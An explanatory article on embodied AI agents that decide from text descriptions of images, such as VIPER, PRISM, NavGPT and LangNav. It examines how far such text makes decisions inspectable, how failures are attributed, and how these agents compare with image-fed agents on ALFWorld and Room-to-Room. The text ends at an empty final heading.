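# Text descriptions as a bottleneck between perception and decision in embodied agents, and how inspectable they make the decision

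## What does it mean for an agent to decide from a written description?

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated character that perceives a scene and acts in it over many steps. In the most common design, a single neural network takes the camera image and outputs the action. Other agents use two models, one that describes the image in words and another that chooses the action from that description. The description is a text bottleneck because visual information reaches the second model only as text. Researchers have proposed this design partly to use the reasoning of language models and partly to let people inspect decisions by reading what passes between the two models.

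An agent in a simulated kitchen might be told to put a hot egg on the countertop. It has to find an egg, heat it and set it down. A single-network agent receives each camera image with the instruction and returns an action. An observer sees an image go in and a command such as "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" come out.

An agent with a text bottleneck describes what it sees in words, then chooses an action from that description. *VIPER* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) shows such an agent heating an egg and putting it on a counter in six steps. The agent first describes a sink under a window, with a tap, a bowl and an apple on the counter, and goes to the garbage can. The next description includes eggs, and the agent takes one. It then goes to the microwave, where its description includes an egg in front of the oven, and heats the egg. Two steps later the egg is on the counter. A person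 can read all six descriptions and the action that followed each one.

The opening description in the first pair mentions neither an egg nor a garbage can, so it can't explain the move to the garbage can on its own. The move must also depend on the goal, the available actions, or patterns the second model learned in training.

The single-network agent computes its action as *a* = *f*(*o*, *g*, *h*), where *o* is the image, *g* the goal and *h* the history of the episode. The other agent first uses a perception module *p* to compute a description *d* = *p*(*o*), then uses a reasoning module *r* to compute an action *a* = *r*(*d*, *g*, *h*). The bottleneck is strict if *r* receives no image features. A side route is any path by which information about the scene reaches the decision without passing through *d*.

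### The models and how they learn

A language model takes text and produces text, and a vision-language model (VLM) can also take images. In a text bottleneck, the perception module is usually a VLM and the reasoning module is usually a language model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) does both jobs, mapping images and an instruction to robot or vehicle actions. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that learning robot control from pixels became practical around 2015 and that VLAs later brought in knowledge from web-scale training. Some VLAs also generate text about the scene before they act, but this text, called embodied chain-of-thought, is not a bottleneck because the model still has access to the image when it acts.

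Researchers still build text-mediated agents alongside vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) presents Thea, a robot agent that gives its language model a structured, readable representation of the scene and treats learned movement policies as tools to call.

Household and navigation agents work under partial observability, meaning no single image shows everything relevant. For example, an egg the agent needs may be in a closed fridge. The agent has to search and remember where it has been, so VIPER's reasoning module receives up to five past actions along with the current description.

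Two training methods recur in this literature. In behavioural cloning, the model learns to assign high probability to the action that an expert took in the same situation. *LangNav* (Pan, Panda and colleagues, 2023) describes a known weakness of this method in navigation. The expert never strays from a good route, so the trained agent has no examples to follow once a mistake takes it off that route. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward when it does well and adjusts to make rewarded behaviour more likely. VIPER trains only its reasoning module, first with cloning and then with reinforcement learning. Both methods score the action without checking whether the description was true or whether the action followed from it for a reason that a reader would recognise.

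### Why people call the design inspectable

Proponents give three reasons for having an agent decide from text. The simplest is that a person can read what the agent perceived. In *NavGPT*, Zhou, Hong and Wu (2023) contrast their navigation agent, whose reasoning they call accessible and explainable, with earlier agents whose planning was implicit.

A second reason is that readers can trace an error to perception or to reasoning. In one failed VIPER episode, the goal was to put a hot potato in the fridge. A potato lay on the table, but the description omitted it, and the agent heated a tomato instead. Aissi and colleagues identify both a perception error and a reasoning error, since the agent should have kept looking for a potato.

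Assigning the fault is not always so easy. In another episode the goal was to put a box on a dresser, the description correctly placed a box on the sofa, and the agent went to the sofa. Aissi and colleagues call this a pure reasoning error, but going to the sofa looks like a sensible way to fetch the box. In later frames the agent takes a box and twice heads for the dresser, but no frame shows it putting the box down. The fault probably does lie in the agent's choices, but the text alone doesn't show which choice was wrong.

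The third reason is that people can edit the text and see whether the decision changes. Pan and colleagues took ten navigation runs that contained an error and corrected the captions by hand. The agent then chose correctly in seven of the ten, and bad captions were not the cause of the error in the other three. This is direct evidence that captions can change the decision, although the sample is small and the editors knew the right answer. The test is weaker evidence about which words the agent relied on, because Pan and colleagues report no comparison with edits that should have made no difference.

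### Faithful and plausible explanations

All three reasons treat the description as an explanation of the action, and an explanation can be convincing without being correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the distinction the field now uses between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that did not produce the prediction.

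Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations matter for text bottlenecks. They argue that human ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who could already tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They also address designs that supposedly explain themselves: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." They expect no method to be faithful on every input, and they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree instead of as a yes or no. Researchers still cannot measure faithfulness directly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, they use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

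The written reasoning of recent VLMs does not always match what influences their answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight VLMs on about 5,300 pairs of images that differ by one removed object. It asked each model the same question about both images in a pair, measured how much the answer probabilities changed, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the object. The reasoning sometimes omitted an object whose removal had greatly changed the probabilities, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal had hardly changed them. The measurement has some noise. A manual audit of 141 examples found that the image edit and its description were correct in 88%, and the check for mentions was correct in 92%.

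These models could see the image throughout, so the result does not carry over directly to an agent whose reasoning module has only the text. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) supplies a useful term for that case, causal faithfulness, which adds the requirement that the model's output depend causally on the text. The text must at least come before the decision, but that is not enough. In the test of eight VLMs, explanations written after the answer tracked the influential objects better than reasoning written before it.

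### What has to hold for inspection to work

A person who reads the description in order to understand the action relies on three conditions:

- **The description is accurate.** It has to match the scene and include whatever the task turns on. Even a faulty description is a true record of the text that reached the reasoning module, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a record of the kitchen. An omission is also hard to notice without the image. Readers of the potato episode can spot the mistake because they can see the potato.
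- **The decision depends on the description.** If the agent would have gone to the garbage can whatever the first sentence contained, that sentence does not explain the move. A strict bottleneck closes off the image as an alternative source, but the goal, the history and the habits formed in training can still settle the choice.
- **The reader can tell which parts mattered.** A description of a counter may mention a kettle, eggs, vegetables, a spoon and a fork. Knowing that the agent used the sentence is less informative than knowing that it used the word "eggs".

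Each condition can fail while the other two hold. An agent may act on exactly the word a reader would pick out, but that word may be wrong. It may also ignore a perfect description.

### The two test environments

Most experiments on these agents use one of two simulated settings. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, a set of household tasks in 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Tasks come in six types. The agent may have to put one object somewhere, do the same with two objects, look at something under a lamp, or deliver an object that it has first cleaned, heated or cooled. Commands are high-level, with "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" standing for a whole series of movements, so a score measures the choice of action far more than physical skill.

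The success rate in ALFWorld is the share of test episodes in which the agent meets the whole goal. If the goal is to put a heated egg on the counter, leaving a cold one there is a failure, although Shridhar and colleagues also report partial credit. The usual test set has 134 tasks in rooms the agent never saw in training. The subsets are small. Only 17 tasks require two objects, so one episode changes the success rate on those tasks by almost six percentage points.

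ALFWorld also has a text-only version of every scene, which the simulator generates from its own records. This text includes object numbers and other facts that a camera image does not show. Agents that learn from it have an advantage over agents that must write their own descriptions, and Aissi and colleagues treat the scores of the agents given this text as those of an oracle.

Room-to-Room is a navigation test in photographed buildings. For *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), Anderson, Wu and colleagues collected 21,567 written instructions, averaging 29 words, for routes through 90 buildings. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints about two metres apart and must decide when to stop. It succeeds if it stops less than three metres from the goal, measured along the walkable route. The path does not matter, so an agent can succeed without following the instructions. On the test buildings,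 people succeeded 86.4% of the time, an agent moving at random 13.2%, and the first trained agent 20.4%.

Papers on Room-to-Room report two further scores. Oracle success counts a run as successful if the agent came within three metres of the goal at any point, even if it didn't stop there. Success weighted by path length (SPL) gives less credit for a success if the agent took a detour.

### The order in which the main systems appeared

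Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, group NavGPT, LangNav and VIPER as systems in which a vision-language model (VLM) describes the scene and a language model decides what to do. The first two were built for Room-to-Room. NavGPT (May 2023) gave GPT-4 descriptions of the surrounding views with no training on the task, and LangNav (October 2023) trained a smaller language model on captions. VIPER (2025) brought the design to ALFWorld with a trained language model. PRISM, by much the same team as VIPER, lets the language model question the VLM about what the first description left out.

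That grouping is hard to reconcile with the VIPER paper, which presents VIPER as the first method to use text between perception and reasoning in visual instruction-based planning. The claim is too broad, because NavGPT and LangNav had already turned images into text and chosen actions from the text to follow an instruction. VIPER's bibliography lists neither. Even older systems outside navigation also used text this way. Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, connected a VLM and a language model through text to plan a robot's pick-and-place steps. ALFWorld, the benchmark used to test VIPER, was released five years before VIPER with an agent called BUTLER, whose object detector filled in template sentences such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1" for a text-only decision model.

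Aissi and colleagues also make the narrower claim that, to their knowledge, VIPER is the first to pair a VLM that describes the scene in text with a *fine-tuned* large language model for this kind of planning. This is easier to defend, because NavGPT involved no training and BUTLER used an object detector and a much smaller text model. LangNav is harder to distinguish from VIPER, since it combined an image captioner with a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter language model. The claim holds only if "planning" means household tasks and excludes navigation. VIPER does go beyond these predecessors by training the reasoning module with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and by tracing an action back to words in the description and from those words to regions of the image.

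## How does such an agent work, step by step?

VIPER is a good example for walking through a single step because Aissi and colleagues published its prompts, its training losses and several of its logs. Its perception module is Florence-2, a small VLM with 220 million parameters, and its reasoning module is Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion.

### From image to action

At each step, ALFWorld supplies an image *o* of what is in front of the agent. Florence-2 receives the image with an instruction *q*, "Describe in detail the image", and generates a description *d* = *p*(*o*, *q*). The instruction is the same at every step, so differences between descriptions come only from the images.

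VIPER then writes a second prompt for Mistral-7B. In one example, the prompt starts with the goal of putting a candle in a cart. Next comes the current description, which mentions a toilet seat, a flush tank, a dustbin, a brush and a wall. The prompt then lists the agent's last five actions: it went to the cart, to two shelves and to the toilet, and then took a candle from the toilet. The prompt ends with "Next action:", which Mistral-7B has to complete.

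The description in this example mentions neither a candle nor a cart. Only the list of past actions shows that the agent has picked up the candle and already visited a cart. VIPER discards all past descriptions, so an object that has gone out of view can affect the next choice only through the list of past actions. PRISM keeps recent descriptions as well as actions.

Mistral-7B does not compose the action freely. It scores every action on a list of possible ones, and VIPER takes the action with the highest score. The list itself contains object names, so the description is not the only text that refers to the scene. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. For an action with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a full prompt *x*, Aissi and colleagues give the score as

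π(*a* | *x*) = (1/*n*) × P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

The method comes from *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which also rescales the scores to sum to one across the list. VIPER's printed formula omits this step, so its scores are not strictly probabilities, though they still rank the actions.

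The division by *n* can change which action scores highest. Suppose one action has three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The products are about 0.51 and 0.53, so the longer action scores slightly higher. After division by length, the scores are 0.17 and 0.09, and the shorter action scores higher. In the PRISM paper, Aissi and colleagues print the formula without the division. If VIPER's code follows its printed formula, an action can be rejected partly because its name is long, and a reader of the description could not tell.

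### How the reasoning module learns to choose

Without training, the agent succeeds on 4% of the tasks that involve placing one object, 6% of those that involve examining an object under a light, and none of the tasks of the other four types.

Training starts with behavioural cloning on 3,382 successful episodes by a rule-based program that comes with ALFWorld. Florence-2 describes the image at every step of these episodes, and training adjusts Mistral-7B to minimise the loss

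L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(*a*ⱼ | *g*, *d*ⱼ, earlier actions)

where θ stands for the weights being trained and the sum runs over every step *j* of every episode. If the model gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. Aissi and colleagues train only a small set of added weights in Mistral-7B's attention layers, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and leave the original weights alone.

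The expert program does not read Florence-2's descriptions. When a description omits the object the expert was responding to, the loss still pushes Mistral-7B towards the expert's action, and the model has to predict that action from the goal, past actions or general patterns such as where eggs are usually found. Cloning can therefore teach an agent to act correctly for reasons that are not in the description.

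The second stage is reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. A second learned function estimates, from the description and the goal, how much reward to expect. The difference between the actual result and this estimate is the advantage *A*, which is positive when an action turned out better than expected. If ρ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

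min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In PRISM, ε is 0.1, so raising a good action's probability by more than 10% in a single round of updates brings no further gain.

PPO took about 200 hours per task type on four H100 processors, compared with about 20 hours for cloning. PPO raised the average success rate of the main version of VIPER only slightly, from 72% to 75%.

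| Task type | Test tasks | Cloning only | Cloning and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| Examine under a light | 18 | 77% | 77% |
| Clean and place | 31 | 67% | 77% |
| Heat and place | 23 | 87% | 92% |
| Cool and place | 21 | 71% | 71% |
| Place two objects | 17 | 53% | 53% |

Aissi and colleagues describe the gain as 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the task, but four of the six scores in the table do not change. They report the cloned agent's score on two-object tasks as 50% in one place and 53% in another. The improvements in cleaning and heating amount to about four extra successes out of 134 tasks. The paper reports repeated training runs for only one task type, with a standard error of three points, so a gain of this size could be partly luck.

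PPO helped a weaker reasoning module much more. When a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model replaced Mistral-7B, PPO raised success on cooling tasks from 40% to 66% and improved every other task type. PPO without cloning reached about 70% success on the two simplest task types and zero on the rest. An untrained agent almost never completes a heating task by chance, so it probably gets no reward to learn from.

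PPO changes only the reasoning module, so it cannot improve the descriptions. Even where training could change perception, reinforcement learning may improve other skills more. *ERA* (2025) trained VLM agents in two stages, first on prepared data and then with reinforcement learning, and classified their remaining errors. The first stage reduced errors of every kind, while reinforcement learning was especially effective at reducing reasoning and planning errors.

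### Design choices that affect inspection

Both stages of training leave Florence-2 unchanged. Aissi and colleagues justify this by performance, since replacing the reasoning module affected success far more than replacing the perception module. Freezing Florence-2 also helps people interpret its descriptions, because the model keeps describing images as it did before it became part of the agent. If training rewarded it for successful episodes, its wording could drift towards whatever helped Mistral-7B, even if people would misunderstand it.

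The reasoning module can still learn to compensate for Florence-2's recurring errors. In the successful egg episode, the description puts the eggs on a kitchen counter and mentions no garbage can, yet the agent correctly takes an egg from "garbagecan 1". Mistral-7B could have inferred the location from its previous action, going to the garbage can, but a reader with only the description would look for the egg in the wrong place.

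The instruction to Florence-2 leaves out the goal, so its descriptions cannot be biased towards what the task requires. This makes a mention of an egg better evidence that an egg is there. Aissi and colleagues later tested a related agent with the goal added to the VLM's prompt, along with an instruction to identify the key elements before describing the image. Success fell from 69% to 64%, and the VLM sometimes described objects that did not exist. The effect on overall description quality was less clear. Word overlap with the simulator's own text fell slightly, but a language model used as a judge chose the goal-aware descriptions about as often as the goal-free ones.

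The drawback is that a VLM that isn't given a goal has no basis for mentioning a small potato over a large cupboard. Florence-2's descriptions often end with phrases like "and other objects", so the reader knows that objects were left out but not which ones.

VIPER also uses greedy decoding, so Florence-2 always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling among likely ones. Aissi and colleagues chose this to reduce invented objects, and added penalties for repeated wording. They selected the instruction by reading sample outputs, and they do not report how many invented objects these settings prevent. Greedy decoding also helps inspection because the same image should produce the same description every time, so an investigator can rerun a step and get the text the agent acted on.

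### Reading two failed episodes

The potato episode, whose goal was to put a hot potato in the fridge, lasted more than 40 steps. Aissi and colleagues print six of them:

| Step | Main objects in the description | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counter, tomato, knife, paper roll | Go to the microwave |
| 7 | Table with a tomato and a box, dustbin | Take tomato 2 from the garbage can |
| 10 | Red oven, tomato | Heat tomato 2 |
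| 16 | Fridge with two tomatoes inside | Put tomato 2 in the fridge |
| 40 | Counter, apple, microwave oven | Heat apple 1 |
| Later | Fridge with two tomatoes inside | Put apple 1 in the fridge |

The agent twice followed the right procedure with the wrong food. None of the six descriptions contains the word "potato", so Mistral-7B could not have learned from them that there was one on the table. A reader can see this from the log, but only if they also have the image.

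The log is less informative about why the agent took the tomato. At step 7 the description places a tomato on the table, but the agent takes one from the garbage can, so the tomato in the text may not be the one it took. The log also omits the scores of the other actions, so a reader can't tell whether taking a potato was on the list or whether the agent nearly chose to keep searching. The paper does not print the 23 steps between steps 16 and 40, and a description in one of them may have mentioned the potato.

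In the box episode, the agent first goes to the sofa, where the description places a box. At step 5 it takes a box from a table. At step 10 it goes to a garbage can, and at steps 16 and 50 it heads for the dresser, where the box belongs.

Going to the garbage can after picking up the box is more likely to be a reasoning error than going to the sofa, but other explanations are possible. None of the six printed descriptions mentions a dresser. The descriptions at steps 16 and 50 use identical words to mention a chair, a bed, a table and a lamp. If the dresser was in view, Florence-2 made a perception error by either missing it or calling it a table.

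Memory may also have played a part. VIPER's prompt holds at most five past actions, so by step 16 it no longer included taking the box at step 5. Unless the agent had picked the box up again by then, neither the past actions nor the description given to Mistral-7B showed that the agent was holding a box. The potato episode suggests that this gap does not always cause failure, because the agent put the tomato in the fridge nine steps after taking it. Still, the fault could lie in the prompt's design rather than in perception or reasoning.

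The same difficulty arises with single actions. In two other examples, the goal was to put a candle in a toilet, and the description mentioned no candle. Aissi and colleagues counted the agent's move to a cabinet as sensible exploration and its move to a toilet paper hanger as a reasoning error. Most people would agree that a cabinet is a better place to look for a candle, but they would be relying on their knowledge of bathrooms, not on the log.

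### Assigning blame

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) take a more formal approach. They call an error decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, turns failure into success. When several errors qualify, they blame the earliest.

In the potato episode, the run might have succeeded if the description had included the potato or if the agent had decided to keep searching, so both errors could be decisive. The description always comes before the action within a step, so the earliest-error rule would attribute the failure to perception whenever both modules fail at the same step. This tie-breaking convention doesn't show that perception mattered more. *SpatialMem* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing several error labels per episode, which suits the potato case better.

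Experts often disagree about which steps in a log contributed to a failure. In a study reported in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked such steps in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three specialists, and 56.1% were marked by only one. The logs came from teams of language models working on general assistant tasks, so the figures may not carry over to household agents, but they suggest that one team's reading of a few episodes is weak evidence of what caused the failures.

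The VIPER paper does not report how many errors came from perception and how many from reasoning. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Aissi and colleagues replaced each module in turn. Replacing Florence-2 with the much larger Idefics-2 changed the average success rate by two points, while replacing Mistral-7B with the smaller LLaMA model lowered it from 72% to 57%. They conclude that reasoning is the more critical part. However, the experiment compares only particular models and would not reveal failures that both VLMs cause. In PRISM, better descriptions raised success from 70% to 77% with the same VLM and language model, so some of the agent's earlier failures came from perception.

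In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues built an agent that explores with a VLM, records facts about the scene, and passes them to a planner with a formal model of what each action does. It succeeds on 90% to 98% of the ALFWorld test tasks, compared with 75% for VIPER. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) classified GPT-4o's failures in household tasks and robot-arm manipulation. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested VLMs that control a simulated body, and used the simulator to check whether the target object had ever appeared on screen.

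| Study | What counts as a perception failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Albinhassan and colleagues, ALFWorld | Missing or wrong facts about the scene after exploration | About 82% |
| *EmbodiedBench*, household tasks | An error at the perception stage, such as misrecognising an object | 4% |
| *EmbodiedBench*, manipulation | The same | 33% |
| *HumanCLAW* | The target appeared on screen but the model did not acknowledge it | 23% |

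Both the agents and the definitions of perception failure differ. If a planner rarely makes mistakes, perception accounts for most of the few failures that remain. Albinhassan and colleagues would count an object that the agent never found as a perception failure, while *HumanCLAW* classifies cases in which the target never appeared as poor exploration, its largest category at 38%. Checking what was on screen removes some of the guesswork, and anyone with access to the simulator could do the same for VIPER's logs.

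A more direct test is to change what the reasoning module receives. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) had VLMs describe an image before they saw the question, then answer from the description alone. Average accuracy was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when the same models answered from the image, so these descriptions preserved most of what the models could use. That is encouraging for goal-free descriptions in general, but a small average loss across many questions is weak evidence that a description will mention the one potato a task depends on.

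The equivalent test for VIPER would be to add the potato to the description at step 7 and run Mistral-7B again. If the agent then took the potato, the omission would be enough to explain the wrong choice at that step. If it still took the tomato, the reasoning module would have failed even with a good description. Aissi and colleagues do not report this test for either episode.

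## What does the agent lose by deciding from text alone?

In household tasks, agents that decide from a written description have done about as well as comparable agents that see the image. In navigation they have done much worse, except when real training data was very scarce. A command such as "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" requires little more than the names of the objects in view, whereas following a route can depend on picking the right one of three similar doorways.

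### Matched comparisons in ALFWorld

Aissi and colleagues compared VIPER with two VLM agents that received the image instead of the description. They trained these agents with the same prompt structure, expert episodes and number of training iterations as VIPER. All the agents in this comparison learned by behavioural cloning only, because computing power was limited.

The first VLM agent used Idefics-2, which is the fairer comparison because it has eight billion parameters, about as many as VIPER's two models together. Aissi and colleagues call its results comparable to VIPER's, and in the PRISM paper they report averages of 69% for Idefics-2 and 72% for VIPER. The second used Florence-2, the small model that writes VIPER's descriptions. It succeeded on 42% of tasks that involve placing one object and 23% of two-object tasks, compared with 80% and 53% for VIPER. VIPER's lead over Florence-2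 doesn't show that text is better than images, because VIPER also has a seven-billion-parameter language model to choose its actions.

In the PRISM paper, Aissi and colleagues made a closer comparison by pairing each VLM that received images with a plain description pipeline that had a similar language model and the same number of trainable parameters. These pipelines leave out PRISM's follow-up questions.

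| Task type | Image: Idefics-2 | Text: Idefics-2 and Mistral | Image: Qwen3-VL | Text: Idefics-2 and Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object | 75% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Examine under a light | 77% | 67% | 67% | 77% |
| Clean and place | 74% | 74% | 77% | 71% |
| Heat and place | 69% | 82% | 74% | 74% |
| Cool and place | 67% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Place two objects | 50% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
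| Average | 69% | 70% | 68% | 69% |

The agents in each pair are not perfectly matched. The text pipelines use more computation in total because they run two models, and the two agents in the second pair also process the image with different VLMs.

Chance could easily produce or hide gaps this small. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the standard error of its score over *n* episodes is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.7 and the 134 ALFWorld test episodes, that is about four percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±11 points. A one-point lead for text is compatible with anything from a true deficit of 10 points to a true lead of 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference, researchers would need about 1,300 episodes per agent.

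This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both agents attempt the same tasks. Counting the tasks that only one agent solves would probably give a more precise answer, but Aissi and colleagues publish only success rates.

Retraining adds more variation. A cloned Idefics-2 agent that sees the image succeeds on 87% of heating tasks in the VIPER paper but 69% in the PRISM paper. Using the VIPER figure would turn the text pipeline's 13-point lead on heating into a five-point deficit. The ALFWorld results make a very large loss from text unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

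### Why the simulator's own text does better

Reflexion, a language-model agent that reads ALFWorld's built-in text and receives no images, succeeds on 91% of the test tasks, compared with 75% for VIPER. In one bathroom scene from Aissi and colleagues, the built-in text lists a spray bottle, toilet paper, a plunger and a cloth on the toilet. The image shows only the spray bottle. The toilet paper is behind it, and the plunger and cloth are not in the picture at all.

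The object numbers in the text also help the agent act. "Plunger 1" in the description matches the command "take plunger 1 from toilet 1", whereas a caption would mention only a plunger. Numbers should help most when an agent has to move two objects of the same kind and remember which one it has already moved. Reflexion's lead over VIPER is indeed widest on two-object tasks (88% to 53%), though VIPER leads on heating tasks (92% to 81%).

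Reflexion scores 16 points higher than VIPER partly because of the extra facts and partly because it can retry a failed task after writing notes on what went wrong. ReAct, an agent that reads the same text without those retries, scores only 54%. The gap between Reflexion and VIPER is therefore a poor measure of what captions lose. Reflexion's score does show that text can hold enough information for ALFWorld, where the commands are themselves text, but getting that information out of an image is harder.

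### How the early navigation agents turned views into text

NavGPT divides its surroundings into 24 views, covering eight directions at three heights. A captioning model describes each view, and GPT-3.5 condenses the three heights into one sentence per direction. An object detector then adds the objects within three metres, with their directions and distances. GPT-4 reads this text along with the instruction and a summary of the route so far, writes out its reasoning, and picks the next viewpoint. The distances come from the simulator's depth records, so NavGPT had information that captions alone could not provide.

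LangNav captions only the views that the agent can move towards. A template puts the direction before each caption, as in "To your 30 degree right is". A fine-tuned Llama 2 model then chooses a direction by repeating the caption for that direction.

*NavCoT* (Lin, Nie and colleagues, 2024) also fine-tuned Llama 2 on captions, but had it reason in three short steps. The model first names the landmark it expects to see next, then picks the caption that best matches it, then gives the action. For example, if the instruction is to go through a sliding glass door and wait on the patio, then once the agent reaches the door, the model should write "patio" and choose the view whose caption mentions one.

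The table below gives the success rates that Zhou and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues reported on Room-to-Room in 11 buildings that the agents had not seen in training. DuET, HAMT and ScaleVLN take images as input.

| Agent | Decides from | Navigation training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | Text | None | 34% |
| LangNav | Text | 10 real routes and 10,000 synthetic ones | 32% |
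| DuET | Images | 10 real routes | 12% |
| LangNav | Text | 100 real routes and 10,000 synthetic ones | 34% |
| DuET | Images | 100 real routes | 23% |
| NavCoT | Text | Full training set and 12,000 extra samples | 40% |
| LangNav | Text | Full training set | 43% |
| HAMT | Images | Full training set and extra pretraining | 66% |
| DuET | Images | Full training set and extra pretraining | 72% |
| ScaleVLN | Images | Full training set and a much larger added one | 78% to 81% |

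These gaps are much too large to be sampling error. The test has 2,349 instructions, so the standard error of a score is about one point, though instructions from the same building are not fully independent.

Zhou and colleagues attribute NavGPT's low score to information lost in the captions and in the summary of the route. That is plausible, but NavGPT also had no navigation training, and Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with images. An untrained version of DuET succeeded only 1% of the time, so text let a general-purpose language model attempt a task it had not been trained for.

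### Where text helped LangNav and where it hurt

LangNav beat the image-fed agents when it had only 10 or 100 real routes, but it also had 10,000 routes that GPT-4 had made up, for which Pan and colleagues paid about $500. Each made-up route consisted of an instruction, a series of captions and a choice at every step. The image-fed agents got no equivalent because realistic images for 10,000 routes would have been much harder to generate.

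Without the synthetic routes, the same Llama 2 model scored 11% with 10 real routes and 19% with 100, no better than DuET. The advantage therefore came from the extra data that text makes easy to generate. The quality of that data also mattered, since LangNav reached 31% with 2,000 synthetic routes from GPT-4 but only 16% with the same number from GPT-3.5.

A second experiment suggests that text itself can help an agent apply what it learned in simulation to real buildings. Pan and colleagues trained agents in ALFRED, a household simulator with computer-generated images, before testing them in the photographed buildings of Room-to-Room. With no Room-to-Room training, LangNav succeeded 18% of the time and an image-fed agent called RecBert 7%. When the agents also trained on 100 Room-to-Room routes, simulator training raised LangNav's success rate from 17% to 24% and lowered RecBert's from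 19% to 15%. Pan and colleagues think RecBert learned quirks of the artificial images that captions left out. LangNav also had a much larger language model, which could account for some of the difference.

With the full training set, LangNav fell behind most image-fed agents. Some of that gap comes from training. The strongest agents trained with an oracle that could supply the correct next move even after the agent had left the route. One version of ScaleVLN scored 73% with the oracle and 47% without it, only four points above LangNav. With its much larger dataset, ScaleVLN scored 78% with the oracle and 57% without it. Pan and colleagues trained LangNav without an oracle or a dataset that large, so its score may understate what a text agent could do.

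The LangNav paper also argues that its agent overfits less to familiar buildings, since the agent's success rate drops by 12 points in new buildings, while RecBert's drops by 17. But the drop is 9 points for HAMT and 2 for the best ScaleVLN agent, so LangNav does not have this advantage over the strongest agents that take images as input.

NavCoT suggests that as training data grows, text loses its advantage well before the agents have the full training set. When Lin and colleagues trained both agents on 3,000 routes, HAMT reached 57% and NavCoT 31%.

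Captions may still help an agent that already has the image. Pan and colleagues gave RecBert both captions and images, and its success rate with the full training set rose from 47.1% to 48.8%. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the gain could be due to chance.

### What the best navigation agents use now

NavGPT, LangNav and NavCoT date from 2023 and 2024, and their captioners and language models are now old. The trained agents with the highest recent scores take images as input. *P3Nav* (2026) reports 76% on the same Room-to-Room test, below the 81% that Lin and colleagues list for ScaleVLN.

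Much recent work uses a continuous version of the test, in which the agent turns and moves through the building instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. *GroundingVLN* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 69.9%. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports 57.5% for a general robot model, and *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports 53.3% for a model with only two billion parameters. All three models receive images, but their scores are not directly comparable with NavGPT's 34% because continuous movement is harder.

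GroundingVLN still writes out its reasoning, but it adds image coordinates to each landmark it mentions and chooses where to go by naming a pixel. Li and colleagues argue that written reasoning without coordinates is hard to check against what the agent sees. Their design keeps readable text but removes the strict bottleneck, since the model receives the image throughout.

Agents that decide from text alone remain competitive with image-fed agents when neither has been trained for navigation. *ProFocus* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to list the objects around the agent with their positions and estimated distances. A language model prompts the VLM to examine particular regions more closely, then decides from the accumulated text. The paper reports the best Room-to-Room results of any method without navigation training, including those that use images. ProFocus also searches over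 places it has already visited, so text alone may not explain the result.

None of these 2026 results isolates the effect of replacing the image with text. PRISM's Qwen3 pair is the closest to a controlled test with a recent model, and its two agents were one point apart. *Perception or Reasoning?* found only small losses when VLMs answered from their own descriptions, but it tested questions about images, not routes through buildings.

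### What words carry badly

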